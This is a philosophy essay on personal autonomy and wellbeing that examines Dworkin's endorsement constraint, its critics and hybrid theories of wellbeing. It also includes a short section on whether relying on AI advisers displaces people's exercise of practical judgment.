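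The point about Christman is fair, but avoiding contradictions is much easier than being right. If autonomy requires getting the reasons right, Mara's worst choices were never fully autonomous, and a manager who prevented only those would take little autonomy from her. Isaiah Berlin feared that rulers would use this kind of reasoning to justify coercion in the name of freedom. O'Shea sets that fear aside because he is describing an ideal of character, not the limits of state power. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, defends a similar account, which puts the capacity to pursue what really matters ahead of being true to oneself, and argues that it need not conflict with liberal politics. The danger of justifying coercion is smaller if autonomy requires people to have and use this capacity but not to succeed every time. Mara exercised her judgment when she thought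 carefully about which coat to buy, even though she bought the wrong one.

### AI and the displacement of judgment

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman apply Aristotle's account to artificial intelligence. They ask whether there would be anything left to worry about if engineers removed the bias from AI systems and made their decisions fairer than human ones. In Yang's (2026) reconstruction of their argument in *Against Moral Deference*, people develop virtues by exercising their reason, and flourishing consists partly in that exercise. Even if every decision improved, handing decisions about hiring, loans and the allocation of resources to software would be a loss, because the people who used to make them would get less practice and do less of what flourishing partly consists in.

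The people these decisions affect also have interests. A loan officer's need to exercise judgment is a poor reason to refuse a loan to an applicant whom the software would have treated fairly. Mara has a stronger case than the loan officer for continuing to make her own mistakes, because she bears most of the consequences.

Yang replies that artificial advisers could train practical wisdom, so long as people heed their advice without deferring to it. Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, who proposed this distinction, take heeding advice to mean considering it carefully and then deciding for oneself. Yang gives the example of a hospital committee that allocates organs. An adviser could compile the medical data and calculate each patient's chances of survival, leaving the members more time to discuss how to weigh quality of life against length of life. When its conclusions differed from theirs,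 the members would have to find the mistake, and they would learn from it whether it was theirs or the adviser's.

Yang expects people to stay involved because they will remain responsible for the decisions and because advisers make mistakes. If its errors are independent, an adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time will get five judgments in a row right only about 77 per cent of the time. A perfect adviser would remove this second reason, and responsibility is a weaker incentive than Yang supposes. People regularly sign binding contracts without reading them. Yang considers Albert Borgmann's example of people who come home tired and sit down in front of the television, though they know a walk would refresh them, and answers that moral decisions often have higher stakes. But many of the decisions people hand over will be small, and each easy to skip.

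This reply mostly concerns skill, as does Mill's comparison of the mental powers to muscles. But losing a skill is different from not exercising it. People who rely on a manager may slowly become worse at deciding, which matters a great deal if the manager might break down. That decline is an effect of relying on the manager, and training might prevent it. The loss of exercise consists in someone else making the decision, so it is immediate and no training can prevent it. The first time the manager chooses for Mara, she misses an occasion to use her skill, even though the skill is intact.

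Suppose Mara spends an hour every evening on a simulator that sets her imaginary dilemmas about careers, marriages and money. Her judgment becomes excellent, while the manager continues to run her life. Anyone whose only worry was that she would be helpless without the manager should now be satisfied. Anyone who still thinks she is missing something must believe that exercising judgment about one's own life is good in itself, since she already exercises it on imaginary cases. Aristotle's distinction between practical wisdom, which issues commands about what to do, and understanding, which only judges, can explain why that would matter. Mara becomes an excellent judge of how people should live, but her conclusions on the simulator don't affect what she does.

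## The endorsement constraint

The endorsement constraint is the claim that nothing can be good in itself for a person unless she sees value in it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended it in "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990), a lecture he later shortened for his book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He therefore thought that a person must believe her life is good for it to be good. Someone who leaves every decision to a manager may still believe that her life is good.

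### What Dworkin claims

Endorsement is a person's own judgment that something in her life is worthwhile. Dworkin contrasts two accounts of what it contributes. On the additive view, the parts of a person's life have value whatever she thinks of them, and her endorsement adds more. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin accepts, no part of her life contributes to its value unless she endorses it. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) reports his example of a misanthrope who thinks other people's love for him is worthless. On the additive view, their love makes his life better, and would improve it more if he appreciated it. On the constitutive view, their love doesn't make his life any better.

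The constraint applies only to things that are good in themselves. Antibiotics can help a man who thinks medicine is nonsense, because they keep him alive to do things he does value. Endorsement alone does not make something good. *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (Clayton 2002) explains that Dworkin thinks the quality of what people do matters too, so a couch potato may gain nothing from his way of life however much he approves of it. Endorsing something also means more than thinking it valuable. *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček 2021) describes adults who consider Shakespeare's plays valuable but don't think seeing them would add anything to their own lives.

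Dworkin also distinguishes two kinds of interest. People have a volitional interest in getting what they happen to want, and a critical interest in things that they ought to want and that their lives would be worse without. Dworkin wanted to sail well, but he didn't think his life would have been worse if he had never cared about sailing. He did think it would have been worse if he had not cared about being close to his children. The constraint concerns critical interests. Dworkin did not object in principle to seat belt laws, which serve a volitional interest, since nearly all drivers want to avoid injury. He objected to critical paternalism, which forces people, supposedly for their own good, into a way of life they see no value in.

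Under the endorsement constraint, a father who sees no value in being close to his children has a worse life because he lacks that closeness, but spending more time with them would not improve his life until he changed his mind.

Dworkin's wording varies. In a sentence from *Sovereign Virtue* that Sládeček quotes, Dworkin says that his life cannot be better for him through "some feature or component I think has no value". This excludes only what a person judges to be worthless, whereas the constitutive view also excludes things she is indifferent to or has never thought about. A man who has never asked himself whether his brother's loyalty has value may benefit from it under the *Sovereign Virtue* wording, but not under the constitutive view.

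### The argument from integrity

Dworkin thinks of a life as a challenge to be met. He contrasts this with the idea that the value of a life lies in the difference it makes to the world, in which case it would hardly matter why a person did what she did. On the challenge model, a life has value in the way that a gymnast's routine does, through how well the person performs. The challenge also depends on her circumstances. Clayton quotes Dworkin's remark that a life of courtly virtue might have been very good in twelfth-century Bohemia but would not be in Brooklyn now. The argument for the constraint then runs as follows:

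1. Living well means responding in the right way to the challenge that a person's situation sets her, so the value of her life lies in her performance and not just in its results.
2. Her motives are part of her performance.
3. She therefore responds in the right way only if she has ethical integrity, which means that she lives out of the conviction that her life, in its central features, suits her situation and that no other life would plainly be better.
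4. Someone who leads a life she does not endorse lacks this conviction.
5. Without integrity, nothing she does can benefit her, however well she does it.
6. So nobody can make a person's life better by getting her to lead a life she does not endorse.

The political philosopher Will Kymlicka uses compelled prayer to show why motives matter. Officials can force a woman to go to church and make the right movements, but Kymlicka thinks this does not improve her life if she believes prayer is a waste of time, even if she is wrong. Sládeček quotes his general claim that nobody gains from a life "led from the outside", according to values they do not hold.

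The example is convincing, but prayer is unusual because it consists largely of beliefs and attitudes. A woman who kneels without them is not really praying, so the officials have not given her the good they intended. Other goods don't depend on attitudes in this way. For example, a boy whose teachers force him to learn French still comes to know it.

The second premise is also not enough to establish the fifth. A person's motives can be part of her performance without all of its value depending on them. If a pianist plays superbly only because her contract obliges her to, her performance lacks something but is still worth a great deal.

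The third premise covers only the central features of a life. A woman convinced that her life is broadly right keeps her integrity even when her employer makes her take a first-aid course she thinks is pointless. The argument therefore gives little protection against interference in smaller matters. The philosopher Martin Wilkinson rejects the argument altogether and says the value of integrity does not support Dworkin's opposition to paternalism.

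### What counts as genuine endorsement

Dworkin requires endorsement to be genuine, because if any approval were enough, a manager could meet the constraint by hypnotising Mara. According to Clayton, a change of mind counts only if the person reaches it by reflecting on the merits of different ways of living.

Approval that comes later can be genuine. Dworkin's example is a child whose parents force him to take piano lessons and who later agrees that they made his life better. But Dworkin accepts such coercion only if it is short and limited, so that someone who never comes to approve of it has not lost much. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) calls these limits arbitrary. They do make sense as a precaution, since a woman whose family forced her into the wrong career may have lost decades, far more than a boy loses to unwanted piano lessons. But the risk of a greater loss does not explain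 why later approval would be less genuine after long coercion than after short coercion.

Wilkinson argues that no version of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds. A monk might be sure for thirty years that monastic life is right for him, then lose his faith at sixty and think he wasted those years. If his judgment at the time counts, the years were good for him, but by the same rule the piano lessons were not good for the boy who hated them. If the latest judgment counts, the boy benefited from the lessons, but the monk's thirty years became worthless when he lost his faith, and an hour of despair on a deathbed could make anyone's life worthless.

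Dworkin could reply that the constraint does not apply to means, and that the lessons were only a means to playing well, which the boy later valued. Dworkin could then judge each period of a life by what the person thought at the time, which gives the right result for both the boy and the monk. But a manager could use the same reply to defend any coercion that reliably led to something Mara would value.

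Manufactured endorsement is harder to separate from ordinary endorsement than the example of hypnosis suggests. A dissenter might attend the state church out of fear, because the government imprisons people who stay away, and after ten years sincerely believe. Dworkin would not count this conversion as genuine endorsement, because threats make it harder for people to judge a way of life on its merits. Yet a boy who came to love music by getting to know it may also have been threatened by his parents, perhaps with no television until he had practised. The dissenter might likewise say that he came to love his religion by getting to know it.

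Requiring reflection does not fully solve this problem. *Liberalism and Paternalism* objects that Dworkin concentrates on people's profound convictions, although many convictions are fairly unreflective and the law inevitably helps to shape them. A farmer's son may love farming because he grew up with it, without comparing it with anything else. If genuine endorsement requires such a comparison, farming adds no value to his life, which is hard to believe. But if no comparison is needed, a manager who gradually accustoms Mara to a way of life may also produce genuine endorsement.

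One could ask instead whether people would still approve after learning how their approval came about. The farmer's son probably would, since he already knows where his love of farming comes from. Someone who learned that a hypnotist had given her a passion for accountancy would probably begin to doubt it. The test works in most cases, but a skilful enough hypnotist could make the passion survive the discovery.

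People also adapt their preferences to a narrow life. Sládeček imagines girls whose community expels those who seek higher education, or makes it hard for them to marry. Some of the girls come to approve of the role they are left with. On Dworkin's view, their approval does not show that the role is good for them, because endorsement is never enough to make something good. The constraint has more trouble with what the girls have learned to reject. Suppose one of them sincerely believes that education is worthless for a woman. According to the constraint, being educated would not be good in itself for her, so by teaching her this belief, the community has also kept her from benefiting in that way.

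Dworkin could say that Nadia's rejection is no more genuine than a hypnotised person's approval. The constraint would then protect only the convictions that people form in reasonable conditions, and somebody would have to decide which conditions are reasonable. Sládeček thinks the state may offer such girls more options, criticise the tradition and press the community to change, but should not penalise girls who know about the alternatives and still choose the traditional role after thinking about it. This is sensible advice for governments, but it leaves open whether Nadia would be better off with an education she saw no value in.

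### Goods that people reject for bad reasons

In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, Arneson (1999) argues that such a person can be better off. His example is Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but denies that it has any value or adds anything to her life, because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. Dworkin has to conclude that writing the poem did not improve her life. Arneson thinks this gives too much weight to bad reasons. He agrees that Samantha would be even better off if she appreciated her achievement, so he holds the additive view.

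A defender of the constraint may answer that the poem is good but not good for Samantha. Franz Kafka was dissatisfied with much of his work, and its greatness does not prove that it benefited him. Arneson replies by comparing two lives that are the same except that one contains excellent poetry. He expects most people to think that life better for the person living it, even if she sees nothing in the poetry. But readers may be responding to the value of the poems themselves, or imagining that she will appreciate them one day. If she dies still thinking they are rubbish, it is much less clear that they made her life better for her.

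Arneson's second version of Samantha is more persuasive. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* describes it as an attack on a weaker constraint, which either desire or endorsement can satisfy. This Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her in return, but she has adopted a Stoic philosophy on which attachments to other people make a life worse. She neither endorses nor desires the relationship. She is quite contented, but her contentment comes from other things. Arneson finds it very implausible that the relationship has no value for her.

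This is a good objection to Dworkin, since a person's theory about love seems a poor guide to what love does for her. It works less well against the weaker constraint. Someone who deeply loves another person normally wants to see him, misses him when he is away and is pleased when he does well. These are positive attitudes towards the relationship, whatever she believes about love in theory. If Samantha has none of them, it is doubtful that she loves him. The case shows that a person's official opinion of a good need not decide whether it benefits her, but not that her attitudes are irrelevant.

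Arneson also attributes the constraint's appeal to the fact that people who see no value in something usually get little out of it. A man who thinks opera is just noise, for instance, will not listen closely enough to enjoy it. It is easy to mistake this generalisation about psychology for a claim about what benefiting a person consists in.

Wilkinson presents Dworkin with a dilemma about serious mistakes. A man who has been told since childhood that he is worthless may believe that friendship has no value in a life like his. If the constraint applies to him, his friends' affection cannot be good in itself for him, which is very hard to believe. If Dworkin makes an exception for such mistakes, the constraint no longer rules out all the paternalism he wants it to, because paternalists mostly want to interfere when people are making serious mistakes.

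### Coercion that leads to a better life

In a 1995 article on Kymlicka, Thomas Hurka distinguishes two versions of the constraint. On the strong version, an activity has no value for a person who does not endorse it, while on the weak version it has some value, but less than if she endorsed it. Hurka argues that only the strong version supports Kymlicka's conclusion that governments should be neutral between ways of living. Suppose that a man endorses watching quiz shows, which is worth 2 to him, and that studying history would be worth 10 if he endorsed it. If he were forced to study history instead and did not endorse it, he would get nothing from it on the strong version, but on the weak version he might get 5, still more than the 2 he got from quiz shows.

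Even the strong version gives less protection than this suggests. If quiz shows are worthless, the man's approval does not make them valuable, so he loses nothing if he is forced to give them up and study history, and he may benefit if he comes to like history. Sládeček objects that he would lose a simple pleasure, and that a list of human goods without enjoyment would be cold. This is a fair point, but it implies that quiz shows were worth something to him after all.

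Hurka also considers milder coercion. Suppose a person can choose among ten activities, and the government forbids only the worst. She can still choose among the other nine by her own values, so she may fully endorse what she does instead. If the forbidden activity was positively bad for her, she is better off even if her new activity is worthless. In another case, a philosopher thinks that reading philosophy is the best way to spend the evening but cannot tear himself away from the television, so his wife forces or tricks him into reading. The constraint does not count against this, because he already endorses what she makes him do.

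Sládeček replies that the philosopher may accept such treatment from his wife but would not accept it from the police. People allow those close to them to do things they do not allow officials to do, and a state that deceives its citizens or pursues a hidden agenda loses its legitimacy. He also complains that Hurka gives no convincing example of an evil activity the constraint would protect. Hurka mentions people who want to ban homosexuality because they think it evil, but Sládeček points out that this is the opinion of particular groups, not a reason a government can give to everyone. Harming other people is really evil, but no liberal thinks people are entitled to do it just because they endorse it.

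These are good reasons to limit the power of the state, but they do not save the constraint. If reading gives the philosopher a better evening, it does so whether his wife or a police officer switched off the television. Sládeček's point is about who may interfere with him, but Dworkin's constraint was supposed to show that interference could not benefit him at all. Arneson adds that some people drift from one goal to another without really endorsing any of them, and that coercion may push them into a life they come to think is best for them. Sládeček answers that drifting may suit someone at one stage of life, and that she need not think those years worthless once she has settled down. That is true of some drifters, but others never believed in anything they were doing, so they had no integrity for coercion to damage.

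### Conditional objectivism

A weaker condition might avoid these objections. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (*Philosophies*) distinguishes four attitudes that a person may have toward an item on an objective list of goods. She may see its value for her and want it, see its value without particularly wanting it, be indifferent to it, or judge after reflection that it has no value for her. The article proposes that the good benefits her, even without her endorsement, unless she would rationally reject it.

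A rejection is rational, in this sense, if it does not depend on false information, muddled thinking, or distortions such as adapted preferences and unexamined prejudices. This standard is procedural because it concerns how a person reached her judgment, not whether her reasons are correct. Samantha has never reflected on her theory of art, so the poem benefits her despite what she says. By contrast, suppose a government disadvantages people who live alone or with an unmarried partner, on the grounds that the nuclear family is the best form of intimacy. If someone knows what family life offers and still sincerely judges that it has no meaning for her, the government cannot claim to be giving her something good.

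The proposal improves on Dworkin's constraint where people are indifferent to a good or have not thought about it, but it has more trouble with Samantha the Stoic. The article counts her rejection of love as irrational because it rests on a mistaken philosophical belief, but a procedural standard does not allow a rejection to be called irrational for that reason. If she has studied Stoicism carefully and knows what she is turning down, she meets the standard, and her relationship has no value for her, which is the result Arneson found implausible. The article admits a large grey area, and mentions people who reject friendship or knowledge because they are hedonists or nihilists.

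Adapted preferences also remain a problem. Arneson once held that a person's wellbeing consisted in getting what she would want after thorough deliberation. He gave up this view partly because injustice may damage some people so badly that they would still endorse their stunted desires after thinking calmly with all the facts. A procedural standard helps such people only if it can identify their preferences as distorted, which is difficult when neither information nor clear thinking would change those preferences.

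According to the article, Arneson also has to rely on people's attitudes. He counts autonomy as a good and argues that losing it can outweigh what paternalism achieves. But he defines autonomy as pursuing and achieving goals that one has adopted after reflection, so nobody can have it without endorsing something. The article argues that this brings back much of what he had rejected. Arneson has a good answer, which is that friendship requires affection, but it doesn't follow that health and knowledge do too. In the same way, autonomy can depend on a person's judgments while other goods benefit her whatever she thinks of them.

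### Endorsing a life that others chose

Even if Dworkin's constraint is correct, it does not require people to run their own lives. A woman whose parents steered her into the family bakery may be convinced at forty that no other life would suit her better. She has integrity in Dworkin's sense, although she never chose to be a baker. Conversely, a man can be the author of his working life without endorsing it, as when he decides entirely for himself to become a lawyer and spends his career thinking that the work is worthless.

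Kymlicka's slogan obscures this difference by pairing a life led from the outside with a life led by values the person does not endorse. In the delegated variant of Mara's case, the manager leads her life from the outside, but by values she endorses. Even in the imposed variant, she may hate having a manager and still think her work and her marriage are worthwhile. The constraint then allows both to benefit her fully. Like the non-alienation Enoch describes, endorsement is about whether a life suits the person, and someone else can arrange a life that does.

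Dworkin noticed the gap himself. Clayton distinguishes two things Dworkin asks people to do: identify with their lives, and identify for themselves what makes a life valuable. Dworkin calls the second "the most important part of the challenge" people face. The child at the piano eventually identifies with his musical life, but his parents were the first to identify its value.

It is hard to say how much influence from others is compatible with finding out for oneself what is valuable. Clayton discusses a government that subsidises secular pursuits because it thinks religious lives are less worthwhile. The subsidies force nobody and leave every way of life available, so citizens can still choose their own goals and identify with them. One might object that people who follow the subsidies cannot take full credit for finding out what is valuable, but private donors who fund the activities they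 believe in have the same effect, and Dworkin does not want to forbid that. A manager who chose Mara's career would have taken this part of the challenge away from her, but one who only made some careers cheaper for her to enter would not have, if people can still judge for themselves when the costs of their options change.

In his later book *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin made authorship an explicit requirement. As Clayton (2013) explains in *Liberal Equality*, Dworkin distinguishes having a good life from living well. How good a life someone has depends partly on luck, whereas living well means striving to create a good life within the limits that dignity sets, one of which is authenticity. People do not live well if others choose their projects and relationships for them, or if they do not assess for themselves whether these are worth pursuing. If Mara delegates her main decisions,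 she does not live well, even if she sincerely endorses everything the manager arranges, but Dworkin's distinction allows that she may still have a good life.

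## Hybrid theories of wellbeing and the place of freedom

Dworkin's constitutive view is a hybrid theory of wellbeing, since it requires both objectively good things and endorsement of them. He reached it by way of integrity, while other philosophers came to hybrid theories out of dissatisfaction with theories based only on goods or only on attitudes.

### Why combine goods with attitudes

In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard uses an example of Richard Kraut's to illustrate the problem with explaining wellbeing by attitudes alone. A man wants to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt, and he spends his winters doing this but takes no pleasure in it. On a simple desire theory, every icicle he knocks down still improves his life, but Kraut thinks none of them does. Explaining wellbeing by goods alone is also a problem, because the goods may mean nothing to the person who has them, as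 when a scholar knows a great deal but is bored by all of it.

Parfit ends his discussion of wellbeing by suggesting that each side saw half of the truth, and that what is good for people may be to have knowledge, mutual love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things. He also thinks some hedonists make a mistake when they imagine knowledge that nobody wants or enjoys, judge it worthless, and conclude that only the enjoyment had value. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because the value may depend on having the knowledge and the enjoyment together.

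Hybrid theorists disagree about which attitude people need to have towards objective goods in order to benefit from them. Shelly Kagan holds that a person is well off if she has objective goods in her life and takes pleasure in having them. Robert Adams holds a similar view, and Woodard reports his example of a woman who swims the English Channel. She is cold, tired and anxious for most of the crossing, but if she savours the achievement afterwards, she enjoys it in the sense Adams's view requires.

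In *The role of well-being*, Raz (2004) describes wellbeing as the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. People can't pursue something wholeheartedly if they resent it or hate themselves. Raz makes an exception for biological needs, so food benefits even someone who eats it grudgingly. He also holds that achieving a goal benefits a person in itself only if she achieves it through her own efforts. If Mara longs to create a garden and the manager has one planted overnight, this part of her wellbeing has not improved. But the manager could choose the goal and leave the work to her. If she comes to care about the garden and works on it wholeheartedly, she meets Raz's conditions even though gardening was not her idea.

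Whatever the attitude is, it has to be about the good in question. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, imagines someone who gets nothing out of a poem but enjoys the chocolate he eats while reading it. He is doing something good and feeling pleasure at the same time, but he is not enjoying the poetry. Someone who is pleased to be reading the poem only because it will impress a potential partner is not enjoying the poetry either. Similarly, a manager who makes Mara's office comfortable has not given her a reason to value the work.

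### Three structures

Theorists can combine goods and attitudes in several ways. Let V be the value that something has whatever the person thinks of it, let E be 1 if she endorses it and 0 if she does not, and let W be what it contributes to her wellbeing. Three simple structures are:

- **Additive:** W = V + 4E. Endorsement adds a fixed amount, here 4.
- **Joint necessity:** W = V × E. Without endorsement, the good contributes nothing.
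- **Multiplier:** W = V × (1 + 0.4E). Endorsement raises the value of the good by a fixed proportion, here two-fifths.

Suppose a friendship has a V of 10 and a hobby has a V of 2.

| Structure | Friendship, endorsed | Friendship, not endorsed | Hobby, endorsed | Hobby, not endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Joint necessity | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 14 | 10 | 2.8 | 2 |

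Dworkin and Kagan accept joint necessity, as does Raz for people's goals. *Hybrid Goods* (Wall and Sobel 2025) describes goods with an additive structure, whose value comes partly from a person's attitudes and partly from the thing's objective features. Woodard's *Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* discusses views on which each component amplifies the other, as in the multiplier. Parfit said that goods without the right attitude would have "little or no value", which leaves the choice of structure open.

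The structures differ most over goods that a person does not endorse. On the additive and multiplier structures, an unendorsed friendship is still worth 10, and the person only misses the extra 4 that endorsement would add. On joint necessity, it is worth nothing. Suppose Mara can have either a hobby she loves or a friendship she sees no value in. Joint necessity favours the hobby by 2 to 0. The additive structure favours the friendship by 10 to 6, and the multiplier structure favours it by 10 to 2.8. On these two structures, a manager who replaced her hobby with the friendship against her wishes would benefit her.

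The additive and multiplier structures give different results for worthless pursuits. If knocking down icicles has a V of zero and the man endorses it, he gets 4 on the additive structure and nothing on the multiplier. The additive structure also makes wellbeing depend on how we count goods. If gardening is one hobby worth 2, endorsing it brings the total to 6, but if we count growing vegetables and growing flowers as two hobbies worth 1 each, endorsing both brings the total to 10, although the gardener does exactly the same things. The multiplier gives 2.8 either way. An additive theorist could avoid this problem by tying the bonus to how much of her life the gardener gives to each activity.

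Joint necessity, by contrast, seems to leave out too much. Brad Hooker imagines Ajay, who has some success in worthwhile pursuits and then discovers a drink that he can savour every night before bed. Hooker thinks the drink makes Ajay's life slightly better, although he is not pursuing anything by drinking it. Kagan suggests that people who enjoy a physical pleasure may always be enjoying the goodness of their own bodies, which would make the drink an enjoyed good. But Woodard points out that this reply does not cover someone who enjoys counting grains of sand.

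Hurka also challenges joint necessity, using a case of excellence without pleasure. Suppose Tiger Woods plays golf only for money and would happily count blades of grass if it paid better. He has plenty of other pleasures, including walking down the fairways in the sunshine, but takes none in the golf itself. If joint necessity is true, his life is no better than if he had earned the same money by counting grass. Hurka finds this hard to accept, because the golf is still excellent. The case is persuasive about the value of excellence but is weaker evidence about wellbeing, since Hurka would like ethics to drop the idea of what is good *for* a person, and Kagan can agree that such a life contains something good without agreeing that Woods is better off.

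Hurka also doubts that hybrid theories are as subjective as they look. Enjoying a poem for its own sake contributes something because the enjoyment fits the poem, and whether it fits doesn't depend on what the reader thinks about her enjoyment. He regards loving good things as a form of virtue, which many objective lists already include. The value of reading poetry with pleasure may then be just the value of the reading plus the value of the fitting response. On this version of the additive structure, the icicle enthusiast's enthusiasm adds no value because it doesn't fit anything valuable. But this version also makes endorsement one more objective good, and someone attracted to hybrid theories because they give people a say in what benefits them may feel that this one doesn't.

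### Goods that leave a person cold

The main argument for including attitudes comes from Peter Railton. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, reports his claim that something is intrinsically valuable for a person only if it has some connection with what would appeal to them if they were rational and aware. Philosophers often call this the resonance requirement. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, says that objective list theories appear to violate it, which has led some of their supporters to hold that people benefit from knowledge or friendship only if they want it or enjoy it.

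Of the three structures, only joint necessity guarantees that nothing benefits a person who is indifferent to it. On the other two, a friendship she is indifferent to can still be worth 10. However, Railton's resonance requirement is weaker than joint necessity, because it concerns what a person *would* find attractive if she were rational and aware. Arneson's Samantha, who dismisses her own excellent poem because of a silly theory of art, would probably admire it if she thought more clearly. Her poem can then meet Railton's requirement even though she does not endorse it. Someone can therefore accept that requirement and still reject joint necessity.

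Objectivists can also challenge the argument directly. Guy Fletcher points out that some goods already contain positive attitudes. Nobody can have a friend without caring about someone, so nobody can be entirely indifferent to a life full of friendship. Woodard replies that knowledge contains no such attitude, and that someone might be happy without valuing happiness. The reply about knowledge is good, but the one about happiness sets too high a standard for avoiding alienation. A woman who adores her friends is not alienated from her friendships just because she has never considered whether friendship is valuable. A life that leaves someone indifferent may seem bad because she is bored or numb, and a theorist can explain that by counting pleasure as a separate good, without making other goods depend on her attitudes.

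Hybrid theories may not satisfy the thought behind the requirement either. Heathwood asks us to suppose that Miles Davis's music is far more worthy of enjoyment than Madonna's, and that we want to give a friend the best possible evening. She would enjoy Davis mildly but be ecstatic at a Madonna concert. If E varies with how much she enjoys herself, Davis might have a V of 10 and an E of 0.3, and Madonna a V of 2 and an E of 1. Joint necessity then gives 3 for Davis and 2 for Madonna, so we should take her to hear Davis, which seems a strange way to treat a friend. Woodard answers that only some hybrid theories have this result, since a theorist can give enjoyment more weight. But the more weight enjoyment has, the less the quality of the music matters, and the closer the theory comes to the subjective theories it was meant to improve on.

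### Olsaretti's argument for freedom

None of the three formulas takes account of how a person came to have a good. If freedom matters on these theories, it has to be because it affects which goods people get or whether they endorse them. Serena Olsaretti argues that it affects endorsement. Her aim is to defend Sen's view that a theory of justice should consider what people are able to do and be, not only what they end up doing and being. Intropi, in *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom*, sets out her argument, which has four steps:

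1. A valuable activity or condition benefits a person only if she endorses it.
2. A person acts under force when she does something because she has no acceptable alternative.
3. People are unlikely to endorse what they do under force.
4. So people are more likely to live well if they are free to take up valuable activities and also free to forgo them.

Intropi illustrates the third step with a flight attendant who exercises because the airline would stop her flying if she gained weight. Without that rule she would still exercise, perhaps twice a week instead of three times, but purely for her own wellbeing. The threat changes her motive, which may weaken or remove her endorsement of exercising.

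The third step is an empirical claim, and Olsaretti accepts that it has exceptions. People compelled to eat properly, for example, will usually still value being well nourished. The claim could also fail more widely, since the flight attendant may resent the airline's rule and still think exercise is worthwhile. The philosopher Simon Clarke holds that the endorsement that matters is of the activity, not the interference. On that view, many people may endorse activities they had no choice about.

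How often they do so matters a great deal. Suppose that taking part in community life has a V of 10. Out of 100 people, 60 would take part freely and endorse it, and the other 40 would spend the time on something worthless that they don't endorse. Under joint necessity, the total gain is 600, and compelling everyone to take part would raise it only if more than 60 people still endorsed taking part. Under the additive or multiplier structure, the volunteers would gain 14 each, or 840 in all, while compulsion would produce at least 1,000 even if nobody endorsed anything. Olsaretti's argument therefore depends on both joint necessity and a strong tendency for force to destroy endorsement.

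### Closing options altogether

Olsaretti considers people whose alternatives are unacceptable, such as severe punishment. Intropi asks what follows when other people make an alternative physically impossible. Someone who loses a valuable option this way loses the chance of that good, however much they would have endorsed it. It is less obvious why a hybrid theorist should object to the removal of a worthless or harmful option, since no good is lost.

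Intropi argues that removing an option may make people value the remaining ones less. If a government made it impossible to produce or smoke cigarettes, some people might find smoking more attractive and abstaining less attractive. If relatives lock someone in the room for the family Christmas, she may come to despise the gathering, and attending it unwillingly may not be good for her at all. Intropi concludes that hybrid theorists have a reason to protect people's freedom to do things that damage their own wellbeing.

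Closing a harmful option can also strengthen people's commitment to something better. The man saving for a house may be more committed to his plan once nobody can sell him a betting app, and a smoker who has failed to quit six times may be grateful for a ban on cigarettes. The argument therefore gives a reason to keep a harmful option open only where closing it would turn people against something better.

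Intropi also explains what the freedom to forgo a good involves. A gaoler can push vegetables into a captive's mouth and move her jaw, but cannot make her perform the action of eating, because she can always stay passive. In that sense nobody can take away her freedom to abstain from acting. But others can take away her freedom to do things that undermine the good, such as overeating, and her freedom to avoid having the good imposed on her, as when doctors feed a patient through a tube against her will. Intropi thinks both of these freedoms need protection.

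A critic may object that endorsement depends on whether people *believe* they are free. Suppose the guest at the family Christmas enjoys herself and thinks she could leave, although someone has locked the door. She is unfree, but her endorsement is unaffected. Intropi replies that people are usually right about which freedoms they have, and that a liberal state should not deceive them about it. Both points are reasonable, but neither identifies anything the guest has lost. The objection to deceiving her comes from liberal morality, not from the hybrid theory of wellbeing.

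Intropi also argues that having alternatives provides evidence of what people endorse. If a woman exercises when she could have spent the day in bed watching television, an observer has better reason to believe that she endorses exercising than if she had no alternative. A state that wants to know whether its citizens are doing well can therefore give them alternatives and see what they do, which is less intrusive than questioning them about their attitudes. Intropi infers that every freedom has some value, whatever it is a freedom to do, but this goes too far. If the only alternative to exercise were eating gravel, the woman would exercise whether or not she valued it, so the observer would learn nothing from the extra option. The evidence is also valuable mainly to the observer, since a woman who already endorses her exercise gains nothing from making it easier for officials to find out.

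### Listing autonomy among the goods

On these arguments, freedom matters to a person's wellbeing only because it makes endorsement more likely. If she endorses her life without being free, her lack of freedom does not make her worse off. In the hidden variant of Mara's managed life, she believes she is choosing and endorses what she has, so a theorist who relies on endorsement alone must say that the secret management does her no harm. Heathwood describes a more extreme case, in which a billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to her, along with a drug that will gradually make her want them all. He suspects that very few people with decent lives would even consider the offer. If the billionaire imposed this change and the new life was full of objective goods, joint necessity would make its value to her depend only on whether the drug worked.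 A theorist could require endorsement to be genuine, as Dworkin does, but would then need to explain why its origin matters, which is hard to do without giving self-direction some importance of its own.

A hybrid theorist can instead include autonomy on the list of goods, along with friendship and knowledge. Suppose exercising autonomy has a V of 10. If Mara values running her own life, the hidden manager deprives her of a good, no matter how much she endorses her job and her marriage.

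How much Mara loses depends on the theory's structure. Suppose she appoints the manager herself because she sees no value in making her own decisions. On joint necessity, she loses nothing by delegating, because autonomy would have been worth nothing to her. Autonomy is then good only for people who value it, much as on a desire theory, and a manager could prevent any loss to someone who does value it by persuading her to stop. On the additive and multiplier structures, Mara loses 10 even though she doesn't value autonomy. The theorist must then reject the resonance requirement or maintain that Mara would find autonomy attractive if she were rational and aware. That may be true of many people who have never thought about autonomy, but it is hard to be confident that it is true of someone like Miriam, the contented Amish woman.

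Autonomy conflicts less with resonance than some other goods do, because nobody can act on her own values without caring about something. A woman who runs a bakery may be indifferent to self-direction as an ideal and still care about her bread, her staff and her plans for a second shop. Counting her autonomy as a benefit therefore conflicts less with resonance than saying that Latin is good for a schoolboy who is bored by it.

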